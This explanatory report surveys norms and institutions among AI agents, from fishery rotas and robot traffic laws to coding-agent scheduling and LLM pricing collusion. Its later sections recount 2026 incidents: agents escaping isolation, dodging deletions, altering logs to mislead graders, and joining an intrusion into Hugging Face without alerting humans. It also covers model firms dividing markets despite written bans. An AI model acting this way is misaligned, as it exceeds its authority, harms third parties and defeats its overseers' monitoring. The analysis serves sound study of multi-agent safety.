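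A newcomer also has to distinguish what a group enforces from what its members happen to do. Wynn and colleagues tested this by adding an agent to a group that discussed difficult exam questions. The two established members followed a hidden rule, such as writing more than 400 words or replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". If the newcomer broke the rule, the established members answered only "No response." If it complied, they shared their reasoning, which helped it get more questions right.

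A newcomer that could only look back over its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule, even when it used a frontier model from the Claude Sonnet family. It did considerably better when a model worked out the rule or edited the newcomer's answer to fit it in a separate step, though the results varied with the model and the kind of rule.

Wynn and colleagues then gave the established members some habits that had nothing to do with the rule. Agents that followed the rule better also copied more of the habits. In one case the rule was to include a certain symbol, but the newcomer's description of the rule also included a second symbol and the words "side" and "velmish". Agents kept copying the habits even when this lowered their score. Children also copy pointless actions, but less when the actions have a downside or another explanation. A newcomer can learn little about enforcement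 from pointless rules if it can't distinguish them from habits.

### Do language models hold norms?

A model can write fluently about fairness because its training text contains many discussions of it. To have a norm in Bicchieri's sense, the model would also need a preference to conform that depends on what others do and what they think is right.

Some models behave as if others' opinions matter. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto et al. (2026) had six models vote in simulated meetings on questions with no correct answer, after colleagues argued for the other side. According to Anagnou and Salge, the models gave way more often when the colleagues had extra information, which might be sensible. But five of the six also gave way more often for social reasons, for instance when the ballot was open instead of secret, or when they would have to keep working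 with the same colleagues.

Anagnou and Salge don't count this kind of conformity as a norm of the models' own. People once enforced conformity on one another, and the models learned the pattern from their writing, but the simulated colleagues could neither reward nor punish anyone. Anagnou and Salge propose three tests that don't depend on what happens inside an agent:

1. Check whether behaviour in the group becomes more uniform.
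2. Take away the agents' means of rewarding and punishing each other. If the uniformity disappears, their reactions were maintaining it. If it remains, it counts as a norm only if the same group enforced it earlier.
3. Run the experiment many times under similar conditions, and check whether groups settle on different rules.

The third test excludes behaviour that competition forces on everyone. For example, firms trading between Chicago and New York cut the round-trip time for data from 16 milliseconds to 13 with a new cable, then to 8.5 with microwave links. Each firm's speed affected the others' profits, but no firm could punish another for being fast. Every such market moves towards the same limit.

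The names that language models agreed on in the naming game pass these tests in small populations, though they pass the third only weakly because interaction skewed the populations towards particular names. By Bicchieri's definition they are only conventions, since each agent gains by matching its partner and no agent needs to think that others ought to match. A test for norms in Bicchieri's sense would need a rule that agents have to give something up to follow. Researchers could then vary separately what the other agents do, what they approve of, and whether they can see a violation.

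The test would also have to avoid supplying the motive, so it couldn't offer points in the prompt. Anagnou and Salge suggest giving agents a realistic task with no score and comparing models before and after they are fine-tuned to be helpful. This could show whether concern for others' approval comes from human text or from later training.

To test whether sanctions work on language-model agents, researchers would have to measure what the agents do rather than what they say. Anagnou and Salge warn that a language model may respond to a sanction by apologising and promising to change, then carry on as before. If harsher sanctions change only the apology, the model has learned how people talk about norms, but the sanctions don't affect anything it acts to protect.

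## Institutions that agents build or are given

An institution is a lasting set of rules for repeated dealings among agents, together with procedures for checking compliance, settling disputes over violations, and changing the rules. Agents can share a norm, such as queuing at a bus stop, without having any of these procedures. A hospital waiting list is an institution because somebody keeps the list, patients can complain about their place on it, and the hospital can change how it ranks them.

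Economists often use the word "institution" more broadly. North (1993), in *Economic Performance through Time*, defined institutions as "humanly devised constraints that structure human interaction", which include laws, norms, conventions and the ways people enforce them. He called institutions the rules of the game, and organisations such as firms and political parties the players. North warned that formal rules usually serve the people who had the bargaining power to make them, so an institution can last without benefiting most of the agents under it.

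In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom treated institutions as games. An institution determines which actions are available, in what order agents take them, what each agent knows and what each action earns, so agents who change their institution change the game they are playing. Suppose two herders who share a meadow are in a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They could agree to graze fewer animals and pay someone to enforce the agreement. Mutual cooperation earns each herder 2 more than mutual defection, so both would accept any fee below 2 each, and either could refuse a bad contract.

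An outside regulator could fine defectors instead, but would need good information. Suppose the fine is 3 points, and the regulator sometimes misses a herder who defected or fines one who cooperated. If the other herder cooperates, cooperating is the best response only when the regulator is wrong less than one time in six. Ostrom thought such mistakes were more common than writers on policy assumed. Herders who use the same meadow every year know more about it, and about one another, than a distant official does.

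### The fishing rota at Alanya

Ostrom's best-known example of users making their own rules is the inshore fishery at Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, which Fikret Berkes had studied. About 100 people fished there from small boats. According to SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery*, the number of net fishers had grown since 1960, and they set their nets so close together that they cut off one another's fish. By the early 1970s, competition for good spots had led to violence, and no crew could predict its catch.

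Members of the local cooperative then began to experiment with a rota. After more than ten years of trial and error, it worked like this:

1. Each September, the fishers list everyone with a licence who wants to take part, including those outside the cooperative.
2. They list the named fishing sites, which are far enough apart that a net at one doesn't block fish from the next.
3. They draw lots for their starting sites.
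4. From September to January, each boat moves one site east every day. From January to May it moves one site west every day, because the fish migrate back.

The fishers hold the draw in a coffee house. When there are more boats than sites, some draw blanks, and their crews rest, mend nets or fish with lines until their turn at a site comes. In 1983, 37 boats shared 34 sites, so three boats sat out each day. If a boat starts again at the first site after reaching the last, it fishes every site once every 37 days.

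### Why cheating is easy to see

Under the rota, no crew has to guess where the others will go, because anyone can work out from a list and a calendar which boat should be at which site. A crew whose turn it is at a good site will almost certainly arrive early, so anyone who has taken it out of turn will meet them. Crews guard the poor sites less closely, but few people would want to take one.

The fishers also don't have to pay anyone to keep watch. A crew that confronts an intruder gains directly by protecting its own catch for the day, unlike a player who punishes a free rider in the public-goods game. The other fishers support the crew because they want their own turns to be safe. Ostrom reports that violations were few and that the fishers settled them easily in the coffee house.

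The draw gives each crew an instruction, much as a traffic light does for drivers. *Community-Level Natural Resource Management Institutions* (Kaivanto, 2018) found that such lotteries can be fair and raise the expected value of the whole fishery. But where some sites yield far more than others, a lottery is not self-enforcing unless the institution has other features to support it. Suppose a good site yields 10 and a poor one 2, and two boats at the same site split the catch evenly. A crew assigned the poor site would get 5 instead of 2 by intruding on the good one, so something other than the draw has to deter it. At Alanya, an intruder risked a fight, the disapproval of the other fishers and exclusion from later lotteries.

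In summer, the fish scatter around the bay and no site is worth fighting over. The fishers then stop the rota and follow a norm of keeping their nets about a mile apart, which requires no list or draw.

Turkish law gave cooperatives a say over "local arrangements", and each year the mayor and the police accepted a copy of the list that the fishers had signed. But the agreement wasn't legally binding, and SES Library considers it unlikely that officials would have enforced it. SES Library found no later studies of the fishery, so the case shows that the rota worked for some years but doesn't show whether it lasted.

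### How well the design principles hold up

Ostrom found that successful communities shared general features, which she summarised in eight design principles, but no particular rule. A daily rota, for example, would make no sense in a forest. The principles apply to common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where it is hard to keep people out and whatever one person takes is no longer there for the others.

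Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked the principles against 91 later studies, with detailed accounts of 77 cases. They split each of three principles in two, making eleven in total. They counted a case for a principle if the community succeeded and had the feature, or failed and lacked it, and against the principle otherwise. The table lists their totals beside the arrangements at Alanya.

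| Principle | At Alanya | Cases for | Cases against |
|---|---|---|---|
| **It is clear who may use the resource** | The signed list | 53 | 10 |
| **The resource has clear limits** | The named sites | 29 | 13 |
| **Rules fit local conditions** | The rota follows the fish | 25 | 5 |
| **Benefits match contributions** | All boats get equal turns | 20 | 2 |
| **Users can help change the rules** | Yearly meeting | 36 | 13 |
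| **Someone monitors use** | Crews see who is at their site | 50 | 13 |
| **Monitors are users or answer to them** | The crews themselves | 35 | 3 |
| **Penalties increase with the offence** | Disapproval, threats, exclusion | 25 | 11 |
| **Disputes are cheap to settle** | The coffee house | 32 | 10 |
| **Government lets users make rules** | Partly, through the cooperative | 35 | 16 |
| **Large systems have several layers** | Little sign of this | 34 | 17 |

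The clearest result is that successful communities usually had monitors who were users or answered to users. Among the cases with information on this point, this was true of 27 of the 29 successful communities and one of the nine that failed. Two forests in Nepal illustrate the difference. In one, the villagers hired two guards, paid them out of household contributions and supervised their work. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, the villagers had no say over them, and people were taking too much timber by the end of the study.

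The last two principles in the table distinguish successes from failures much less well. Most of the successful communities had the government's acceptance and several layers of organisation, but so did 13 of the 20 failures. These features may help, but they clearly aren't enough for success.

This evidence is limited because Cox and colleagues had to rely on what the original researchers chose to describe, and most cases lacked information on several principles. They also left out cases with mixed results, which may make the principles look better at predicting success than they are. Associations can also mislead about cause. A study of 95 community forests in India found that those with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards once a forest was already in trouble.

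### Where the principles fail

Most of the criticism that Cox and colleagues found was theoretical, and much of it concerned boundaries. Herding groups in the Sahel, on the southern edge of the Sahara, have overlapping territories and negotiate access as they need it. A fixed boundary could leave a group without grazing in a dry year. Penalties may also be unnecessary where people have strong ties. In one district of Zimbabwe, villagers preferred spending time reaching agreement about water to punishing one another. The village that managed its water best also did well at farming and held frequent, cheerful social events.

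A community can also follow a principle only on paper. For example, everyone may have the right to attend the meeting that sets the rules, but a few powerful families or officials make the decisions. A researcher who uses the eight principles as a checklist could easily miss this.

Rules imposed from outside can be worse than none if they replace rules that worked. In Thailand, Niger, Nepal and India, governments nationalised forests that villages had long managed. Ostrom explains that some governments couldn't employ enough foresters to enforce the new regulations, and paid the ones they had so little that many took bribes. In practice, anyone could then use forests once reserved for the villagers.

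### Traffic laws for robots

Robots that share a building need rules that work from the first day, unlike the fishers at Alanya, who spent a decade improving theirs. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) uses the example of a plan to put about 100 mobile robots in a Stanford University building, with department members each programming their own. No single programmer could plan for all the robots, especially as robots came and went. If the robots negotiated whenever their paths crossed, they might spend nearly all their time negotiating.

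Shoham and Tennenholtz proposed that designers establish a social law in advance, meaning a set of restrictions that every programmer obeys. For instance, if all robots must keep to the right, each programmer gives up some routes but can be sure their robot will never meet another head-on.

They tested the idea mathematically on a square grid, *n* squares wide, where each robot can move to a neighbouring square or stay put. Two robots collide if they are in the same square. If the robots have no sensors, a very strict law will prevent collisions by making them all keep moving, at the same speed, along a single winding loop that passes through every square. This leaves them no choice of route. On a grid of 100 by 100, a robot would have to travel 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it.

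A better law is possible if robots can detect others in the squares next to them. Under this law, a network of one-way streets covers the grid. At a junction, the robot that arrived first goes first. Each block between the streets has a fixed entrance and a fixed exit, and a robot may change streets only a limited number of times per trip. Otherwise the robots plan their own routes. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that the robots never collide, and that a trip of *t* steps on an empty grid takes at most about *t* + 2*n* steps on a shared one, where *n* is the grid's width. A trip of *n* steps therefore takes at most about three times as long as it would on an empty grid. This guarantee holds only if the grid is large and has at most roughly √*n* robots.

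Each programmer can rely on the restrictions that the law places on everyone, much as a crew at Alanya can rely on the list, so no robot needs to know where the others are going.

### Why a good law is hard to find

Shoham and Tennenholtz call a law for mobile robots useful only if a robot can get from any important place to any other, whatever the other robots do within the law. A law can fail this test by banning too little, so that other robots get in the way, or by banning too much, so that a robot has no legal route. A law that banned all movement, for example, would prevent every collision, but no robot could go anywhere.

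Suppose a warehouse's aisles are so narrow that a robot can count on driving north along one only if the law bans driving south there. One journey is possible if aisle 1 runs north, aisle 2 runs south or aisle 5 runs north. Another is possible if aisle 1 runs south, aisle 3 runs north or aisle 5 runs south. The designer has to find one set of directions that makes hundreds of such journeys possible. With 30 aisles there are more than a billion sets to choose from, and every extra aisle doubles the number.

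A designer can check a proposed set quickly by going through the journeys one by one, but finding a set that works can take a very long time. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that finding a useful law is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give a fast way to solve every other problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found such a method, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof turns a standard logic puzzle, of the same form as the aisle problem, into a search for a social law.

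Designers can spend a long time searching for a law because they have to find it only once, before the robots start. The search is also much easier for some kinds of system. For example, a fast method exists if a robot's state divides into separate parts, such as its position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each part.

The more serious limitation is that all the robots have to obey. Shoham and Tennenholtz left open what would happen if some didn't, or if the designers didn't know in advance what kinds of robot would turn up. A fisher who takes someone else's site at Alanya can expect trouble, but the traffic law doesn't penalise a robot for driving the wrong way down a one-way street. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes that institutions for AI agents should include monitoring, penalties and enforcement roles that operate while the agents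 are running. Somebody would need enough control over the agents' environment to set this up. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a course outline from the Cooperative AI Foundation, points out that whoever has this control, such as the owner of a social media platform, may not want to promote cooperation.

### Five coding agents and one machine

Agents can also build their own arrangements on top of the rules they are given. *SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studied this with language-model agents that write software. In each run, five agents shared one machine while working on separate tasks. Each task was to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that the agent could run but not read. An agent could learn what the program did, and test its own version, only while it had the machine.

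In the basic set-up, each agent had 25 minutes and 1,000 credits for a task, and did up to four tasks in a row. Time spent negotiating didn't count towards the deadline, but time spent waiting for the machine did. Agents were not supposed to reveal how much time or credit they had left. They shared out the machine in repeated rounds:

1. Each agent that wanted the machine stated its preferred place in the queue, the number of seconds it needed and its bid, and gave its reasons.
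2. Agents could then send one another private messages.
3. Each agent voted on the order, and a scheduler used the votes to allocate time.

The instructions made bids the main basis for deciding the order, but left the agents to work out how to handle ties and competing needs. After each task, every agent wrote a report on its progress and negotiations, which it could use in the next task.

Kumar and colleagues analysed more than 1,500 records of these agents at work, covering eight models. They sorted the agents' behaviour into 21 categories, such as returning a favour or serving the shortest job first. The table shows the percentage of first-task rounds in which some of these behaviours appeared.

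| Model | Reciprocity | Forming coalitions | Concern for reputation | Making rules | Shortest job first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 19 | 14 | 30 | 19 | 44 |
| **Kimi K3** | 13 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 32 |
| **GLM-5.3** | 18 | 27 | 6 | 5 | 26 |
| **GLM-5.2** | 21 | 16 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| **Kimi K2.6** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 29 |
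| **gpt-oss-120b** | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

The first four are recent large models. The others are either older or built to be cheap, and they mostly relied on familiar scheduling rules. Being recent is not enough, since GPT-5.6 Luna is recent but small and formed no relationships. With more time to reason, it used more varied tactics but still formed none.

### Deals, tie-breaks and reputations

Some agents made deals that lasted beyond the round. In one run, two GLM-5.3 agents bid the same amount for the same length of time, and one offered a commitment about future ties in return for going first. Agents sometimes kept such promises even when they would have gained by breaking them. One explained that a commitment has to hold even when keeping it means giving something up.

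Agents also made rules for everyone. One proposed breaking ties by task number, lowest first, because all the agents could apply that rule without discussing it. Another agent later cited it as the established tie-break. The rule began as a focal point and became a convention, so the agents didn't have to argue over each new tie.

This saving may explain why agents that could revise their bids during a negotiation made or cited rules more often in later tasks. They did so in 33 per cent of cases in the first task and 73 per cent in the third. When bids were fixed, the share fell from 48 to 37 per cent. Kumar and colleagues suggest that agents turned to rules after finding that repeated haggling took effort and gained them little.

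Some of the arrangements were unfriendly. In 2 to 6 per cent of rounds, agents based on three of the models favoured a coalition partner over others with similar claims. Very rarely, an agent dealt with each of its rivals separately to try to stop them from coordinating.

Kumar and colleagues call any rule, norm or commitment an "emergent institution" if the agents devise it themselves and it outlasts the round. This definition is broad enough that it can include an agreement between two agents to take turns, even though nobody has the job of checking on it or settling disputes about it. The tie-break rule comes closer to an institution, because the vote gave agents a regular way to apply it.

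### Memory, money and deadlines

The agents' relationships depended on memory. When their memory lasted beyond a single round, GLM-5.3 agents showed reciprocity in 18 per cent of rounds and formed coalitions in 27 per cent. Without it, they did neither. An agent can't return a favour it has forgotten, but it could still have proposed a coalition. None did, which suggests that the agents made such offers only when they could expect something later, rather than using friendly language out of habit.

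Even with memory, the relationships tended to weaken. GLM-5.3 agents relied on them less and bid more later in a run, and the median winning bid in one version of the experiment rose from 350 to 625 credits. The experiment's design may be partly responsible, because the reports encouraged agents to drop any strategy that hadn't completed the task, and no agent of any model completed its first task. Agents may therefore have abandoned cooperation because the programming was too hard.

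In another version, one agent had 500 more credits than the rest. With GLM-5.3, this richer agent came first in 45 per cent of the rounds it entered while it still had more than two-thirds of its budget, but in only 11 per cent once it had less than a third. Five equally successful agents would each come first 20 per cent of the time. The richer agent had spent heavily at the start and could no longer compete. With GPT-5.6 Luna, by contrast, the richer agent came first in 84 per cent of rounds when it had most of its budget left and in 53 per cent when it was running low.

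Kumar and colleagues also gave GLM-5.3 agents different deadlines, from 10 to 25 minutes. In the first task, agents short of time bid an average of 101 credits, compared with 46 for those with time to spare. By the third task, agents short of time bid 70 and the others bid 225. The agents' explanations suggest that they had become better at judging when a task was hopeless, and gave way to others who could still use the machine. This may be sensible for the group, but an agent's owner might not want it to give up its turn.

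### What the experiment leaves open

Three language models, one of them GPT-5.6 Luna, judged which behaviours appeared in each round. They worked from what the agents wrote, and an agent may write about its reputation without acting out of concern for it. GLM-5.3 sometimes suspected that the negotiation was a test, but only when it had no time left and so couldn't make a valid request.

Kumar and colleagues did not test enforcement, so it is unclear whether an agent that broke a deal would have lost its partner's help. To find out whether these arrangements could survive a determined cheat, someone would need to have agents break their promises on purpose and watch how the others respond. Most of the variations also used only GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and agents based on different models may not form such relationships with one another. If stronger agents form them only among themselves,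 people who use cheaper agents could be served last.

No one has shown that the agents did better with these arrangements than without them. They might have produced more working code if a simple scheduler had given each agent the machine in turn, with no negotiation. Kumar and colleagues propose comparing the two approaches on missed deadlines, progress on the tasks and how evenly the agents share the machine.

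## When agents coordinate at other people's expense

Agents can coordinate to their own advantage and leave other people worse off. Some of the coding agents that shared a machine formed coalitions against agents with similar claims, and punishment can sustain a harmful rule that every member of a group follows. Simon (2026), in *The Crowd in the Machine*, separates three questions about such groups: whether the agents coordinate well, whether the beliefs that guide them are true, and whether they act within their authority. A rescue team with an outdated map may cooperate smoothly and follow its orders but still search the wrong valley. Burglars may coordinate just as well and have accurate information about a house, but they have no authority to take anything from it.

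An agent can harm people even when it stays within its authority. A shop owner can legitimately tell a program to raise profits, and customers may be worse off if it succeeds.

### Sellers that learn only from profit

Suppose two shops sell the same item to 100 customers a day. The item costs each shop 4, and each can charge 10 or 8. Customers go to the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices are equal. The table shows their daily profits.

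| | Other charges 10 | Other charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge 10** | 300, 300 | 0, 400 |
| **Charge 8** | 400, 0 | 200, 200 |

The shops are in a prisoner's dilemma, but their customers gain when both defect. Customers pay 800 a day in total if both shops charge 8, and 1,000 if both charge 10.

A program could instead set each shop's price using a method called Q-learning. For each pair of prices the shops might have charged the day before, the program estimates the long-run profit from charging 10 today and from charging 8. It starts by trying prices at random, corrects its estimates as profits come in, and experiments less over time.

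One program, while still experimenting, will sometimes charge 8 when the other charges 10, and earn 400 that day. The other earns nothing, so it learns to respond to a cut by cutting its own price. Suppose both then charge 8 for two days before returning to 10, which they have found pays better. Over the three days, the first program earns 400 + 200 + 200 = 800, but it would have earned 900 if both had stayed at 10. It lowers its estimate of what a cut earns, and eventually both programs stay at 10, although they have never communicated and nobody told them to keep prices high.

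Simulations published in 2020 and 2021 showed that Q-learning programs can reach high prices in this way, according to a review by Pierucci and colleagues. Price stability depended on the timing of price changes and on what the sellers could observe.

Later work raised doubts about how much of this was coordination. Suppose each program keeps one estimate of its earnings per price, and both happened to try 8 on the same days and 10 on the same days. Each has recorded 200 for charging 8 and 300 for charging 10. If they stop experimenting now, both stay at 10, and neither records the 400 it could earn by undercutting the other. A 2023 study in the same review suggests that poor experimentation explains some apparent collusion. A regulator could distinguish this from coordination by making one program cut its price. Programs that retaliate would have a short price war and return to 10, while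 programs that had experimented too little would learn that undercutting earns more.

The prices also depend on the learning rule. Two programs that learned from regret, as described earlier, would both end up charging 8, which is bad for the shops but good for their customers.

More recent studies use language models, and some include the customers' own agents. Pierucci and colleagues describe research from 2026 in which online platforms and sellers separately learned complementary strategies that exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. Customers lost out, though the platforms and sellers had made no agreement. Such cases are hard for competition authorities, who have to distinguish firms that have made an agreement from firms that merely behave alike.

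### Language models that divide a market

Firms can also raise prices by staying out of each other's markets. Lin and colleagues studied this in 2024 with language models in a Cournot market, where firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Two firms could each make goods A and B. The first firm's costs were 40 a unit for A and 50 for B, and the second firm's were the reverse. The price of each good was 100 minus half the total quantity on sale.

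In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. Both goods sell for about 63, and each firm earns 1,444. If each firm makes only its cheaper good, the most profitable quantity is 60 units, which sell for 70 each and earn the firm 1,800. Either firm could gain another 200 by also making 20 units of the other good, but this would cost its rival 600, and the rival could do the same in return.

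Lin and colleagues used GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, which could not message each other. In all ten runs with these costs, each firm came to dominate the good it made more cheaply.

Pierucci and colleagues rebuilt this market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used three pairs of identical models and three mixed pairs, and ran each pair 15 times under each of three regimes. With no governance, the models tried to maximise profit. Under written principles, their prompts also forbade collusion and market division, but nobody enforced the ban. Under enforced rules, a separate program checked the public sales figures every round and could warn, fine or suspend a firm. Fines started at 35 per cent of the round's profit and rose to 75 and then 100 per cent. Firms could reduce their fines by going back to competing, and the rules and penalties were public.

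Penalties deter a profit-seeking firm if the chance of a penalty times its size is at least as large as the gain from breaking the rule. In the example, dividing the market adds 356 to a firm's profit each round. A fine of 35 per cent takes 630 of the 1,800, so the chance of being fined must be at least 56 per cent to cancel the gain. With a fine of 75 per cent, a 26 per cent chance is enough.

Pierucci and colleagues measured how much each good's sales were concentrated in one firm and how much each firm specialised in one good. They compared both figures with the Nash equilibrium and graded each run from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe).

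| | No governance | Written principles | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average grade** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Concentration above equilibrium** | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| **Specialisation above equilibrium** | 137% | 125% | 27% |
| **Total profit** | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The specialisation figures are for whichever firm specialised more. Written principles made little difference. Pairs of GPT-5 Mini even had a higher average grade with them (3.60) than without (2.93), though that could be chance in 15 runs. Enforced rules lowered the average grade for all six pairs, but the firms didn't always comply. The program issued 427 fines and 303 warnings, and penalised or warned at least one firm in 81 of the 90 runs.

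It is less clear whether customers benefited. The enforcement program monitored concentration and specialisation, which the grades also measure, so the firms may have learned to keep those two figures down without competing harder in other ways. Dividing a market also doesn't always raise prices. The firms in the 2024 experiment often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. That would count as severe collusion on this scale, yet the price would be 57.5, lower than in the Nash equilibrium. Total profit fell by 16 per cent under the enforced rules, but fines account for part of that drop.

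The answers to the three questions depend on the regime. With no governance, firms that divided the market were following their instructions, even if customers paid more. Under the second regime, written principles forbade dividing the market, but most pairs did it anyway.

### Agents on an old wiki

The firms in this experiment only chose quantities, as they were supposed to. In 2026, two groups of OpenAI agents opened their own communication channels although they were supposed to work alone.

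The first group had to research timed series of questions online. The agents could read web pages but were not supposed to write to them. According to collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a report by independent researchers, they got past this restriction and began posting on DseWiki. People had edited this German-language programming wiki only 20 times in the previous decade. At first the agents posted useful links. From mid-June they also wrote to one another, asked for answers and pooled results. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, though the number of agents may be different.

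The agents adapted quickly. When one noticed that the site's administrator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name started with ZZZ. Another posted a way around a restriction, and 14 minutes later a third reported that the workaround had worked. These agents coordinated well and checked at least one of the claims they shared, but they were cheating on their tasks and using someone else's website to do it.

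The researchers could see what the agents posted but not their private reasoning, and they could not tell whether the tasks were part of training or testing. Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, the day after visits from internet addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers think the company probably intervened. Fortune (2026) later reported that agents had reached 12 more websites and that some activity took place before and after the period first described.

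### Agents in a shared cache

The second group appeared in July during ExploitGym, a test in which agents had to exploit software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 1,200 found each other through a shared cache of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They got past several restrictions, and about 700 joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

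Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how the agents soon developed conventions for sharing work. "HOLD" asked others to wait, "VETO" blocked a proposal, and an "owner" was responsible for a file or project. In one case, a shared file and its owner both disappeared. Another agent had a copy of the file but was not supposed to replace it. That agent looked up what others had done in a similar case, announced a countdown and waited for a veto. None came, so it replaced the file, and the owner thanked it after returning.

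The conventions often failed. One agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead with a risky plan. Another complained that someone had changed a shared file despite its "HOLD". Some agents followed the rules even when it meant waiting, but it is unclear whether those that broke them faced any consequences. Simon therefore does not call the rules enforced norms.

Leaders also emerged. An agent whose budget was running out gave its notes to a newcomer with the same task and far more budget left. The newcomer sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work that could be traced to it. Its authority was temporary, and other agents led the intrusion. When the most important of these stopped running early on 12 July, along with many others, activity fell sharply.

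Anyone could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted to accidentally impersonating another. Some agents then began to sign their messages with a code that others could check but not forge. At least 19 agents adopted the scheme and sent 429 signed messages. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the intrusion took part, and many of them knew it was outside their task. One agent judged the intrusion malicious and stayed out. Another asked permission to email a stranger about access to some data, and didn't send the email after the request was vetoed on ethical grounds. OpenAI reported that some agents "walked away", as quoted in ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident*. Only three to six of all the agents studied considered alerting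 a human, and none did.

The counts of agents and messages are more reliable than the accounts of how the agents worked together. There was too much material for people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. They warn that the model may "exaggerate the impressiveness and coordination of agent activities". Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

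### A false belief about the grader

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out an unintended way to get the correct answers. Submitting those answers would have earned them full marks, but they believed a grader would read the record of their actions and reject any answer they had not found in the intended way. So they spent days on other projects instead, including the intrusion.

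They got this idea from a published description of the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's own version of the grader never made that check. Some agents altered small parts of their records to experiment with misleading a reader that did not exist. Others ran experiments likely to ruin their own chances, to help the group learn more about the grader. The agents learned something about how the grader ran, but not that their central assumption was wrong.

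Agreement among the agents made the belief look better supported than it was. Suppose an agent thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, then hears it from a source that is right 80 per cent of the time. It should now be 80 per cent sure. If three such sources had checked the claim independently, it could be more than 98 per cent sure. But if all three had read the same document, it should still be only 80 per cent sure, however many others had read it too. Signatures don't help, because they show who sent a message, not whether it is true. Simon adds that signatures might even help a false belief spread, if agents trust a claim more when they know where it came from.

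This group coordinated well enough to do things that Wijk and colleagues think no single agent of similar ability could have done. But its most important belief was false, and it acted far outside its authority. Correcting the belief might have ended the intrusion sooner, but only because the agents would have realised they could already cheat successfully.

### A society or many copies of one model

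Simon, who has studied how people communicate in disasters, describes both groups as social networks. When people lose their usual means of communication, they gather on whatever channel is left, make up rules for using it, and often make sacrifices to help strangers. The psychologist Michael Morris goes further in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students* (2026), where he calls the cache group a "tribe" that had norms, self-sacrifice and institutions, and was becoming conscious of itself as a community.

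A simpler explanation is that identical models under identical pressure tend to act alike. About 95 per cent of the agents in the cache incident were copies of one research model. They had similar instructions, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed came from the 198 (out of 898) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI believes the habit of opening unauthorised channels grew out of training in which agents were meant to work together. Two agents also separately invented personal mailboxes within about five hours of each other. Nobody answered the first, but the second began to receive messages, and other agents copied the idea. Simon accepts that shared training could explain such parallel inventions.

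Similarity alone can't explain everything the agents did, since some gave out work and others took it. Participation in the intrusion rose from about 20 per cent to more than 90 per cent of active agents after one of them confirmed that a method worked, so they were evidently responding to one another's messages. But they could have done this without feeling that they belonged to a group. The agent that gave out the most assignments had a large budget and had inherited a thorough set of notes, which may be enough to explain its role. The agents' references to a "collective" are weak evidence of a shared identity, because the models were trained on a great deal of human writing about groups.

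Communication doesn't guarantee good teamwork. In Silo-Bench, a benchmark Simon cites, each agent holds part of the information needed to solve a problem. The agents exchanged plenty of messages but often failed to combine what they knew, and groups of 50 or more never solved the hardest problems. Simon suggests that a pressing shared task helps agents form a working group, but these agents had such a task and still often failed.

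The simpler explanation accounts well for why so many agents wanted the same thing and trusted one another so readily, while the messages account for how they divided the work. One agent gave both kinds of reason for continuing with the intrusion: "task impossible, peers doing it". To find out how much each contributed, researchers could give copies of one model the same impossible tasks with and without a shared channel, then repeat the test with a mixture of models. Pairs of different models divided the Cournot market about as readily as pairs of identical ones, so a mixed group wouldn't necessarily be safer.
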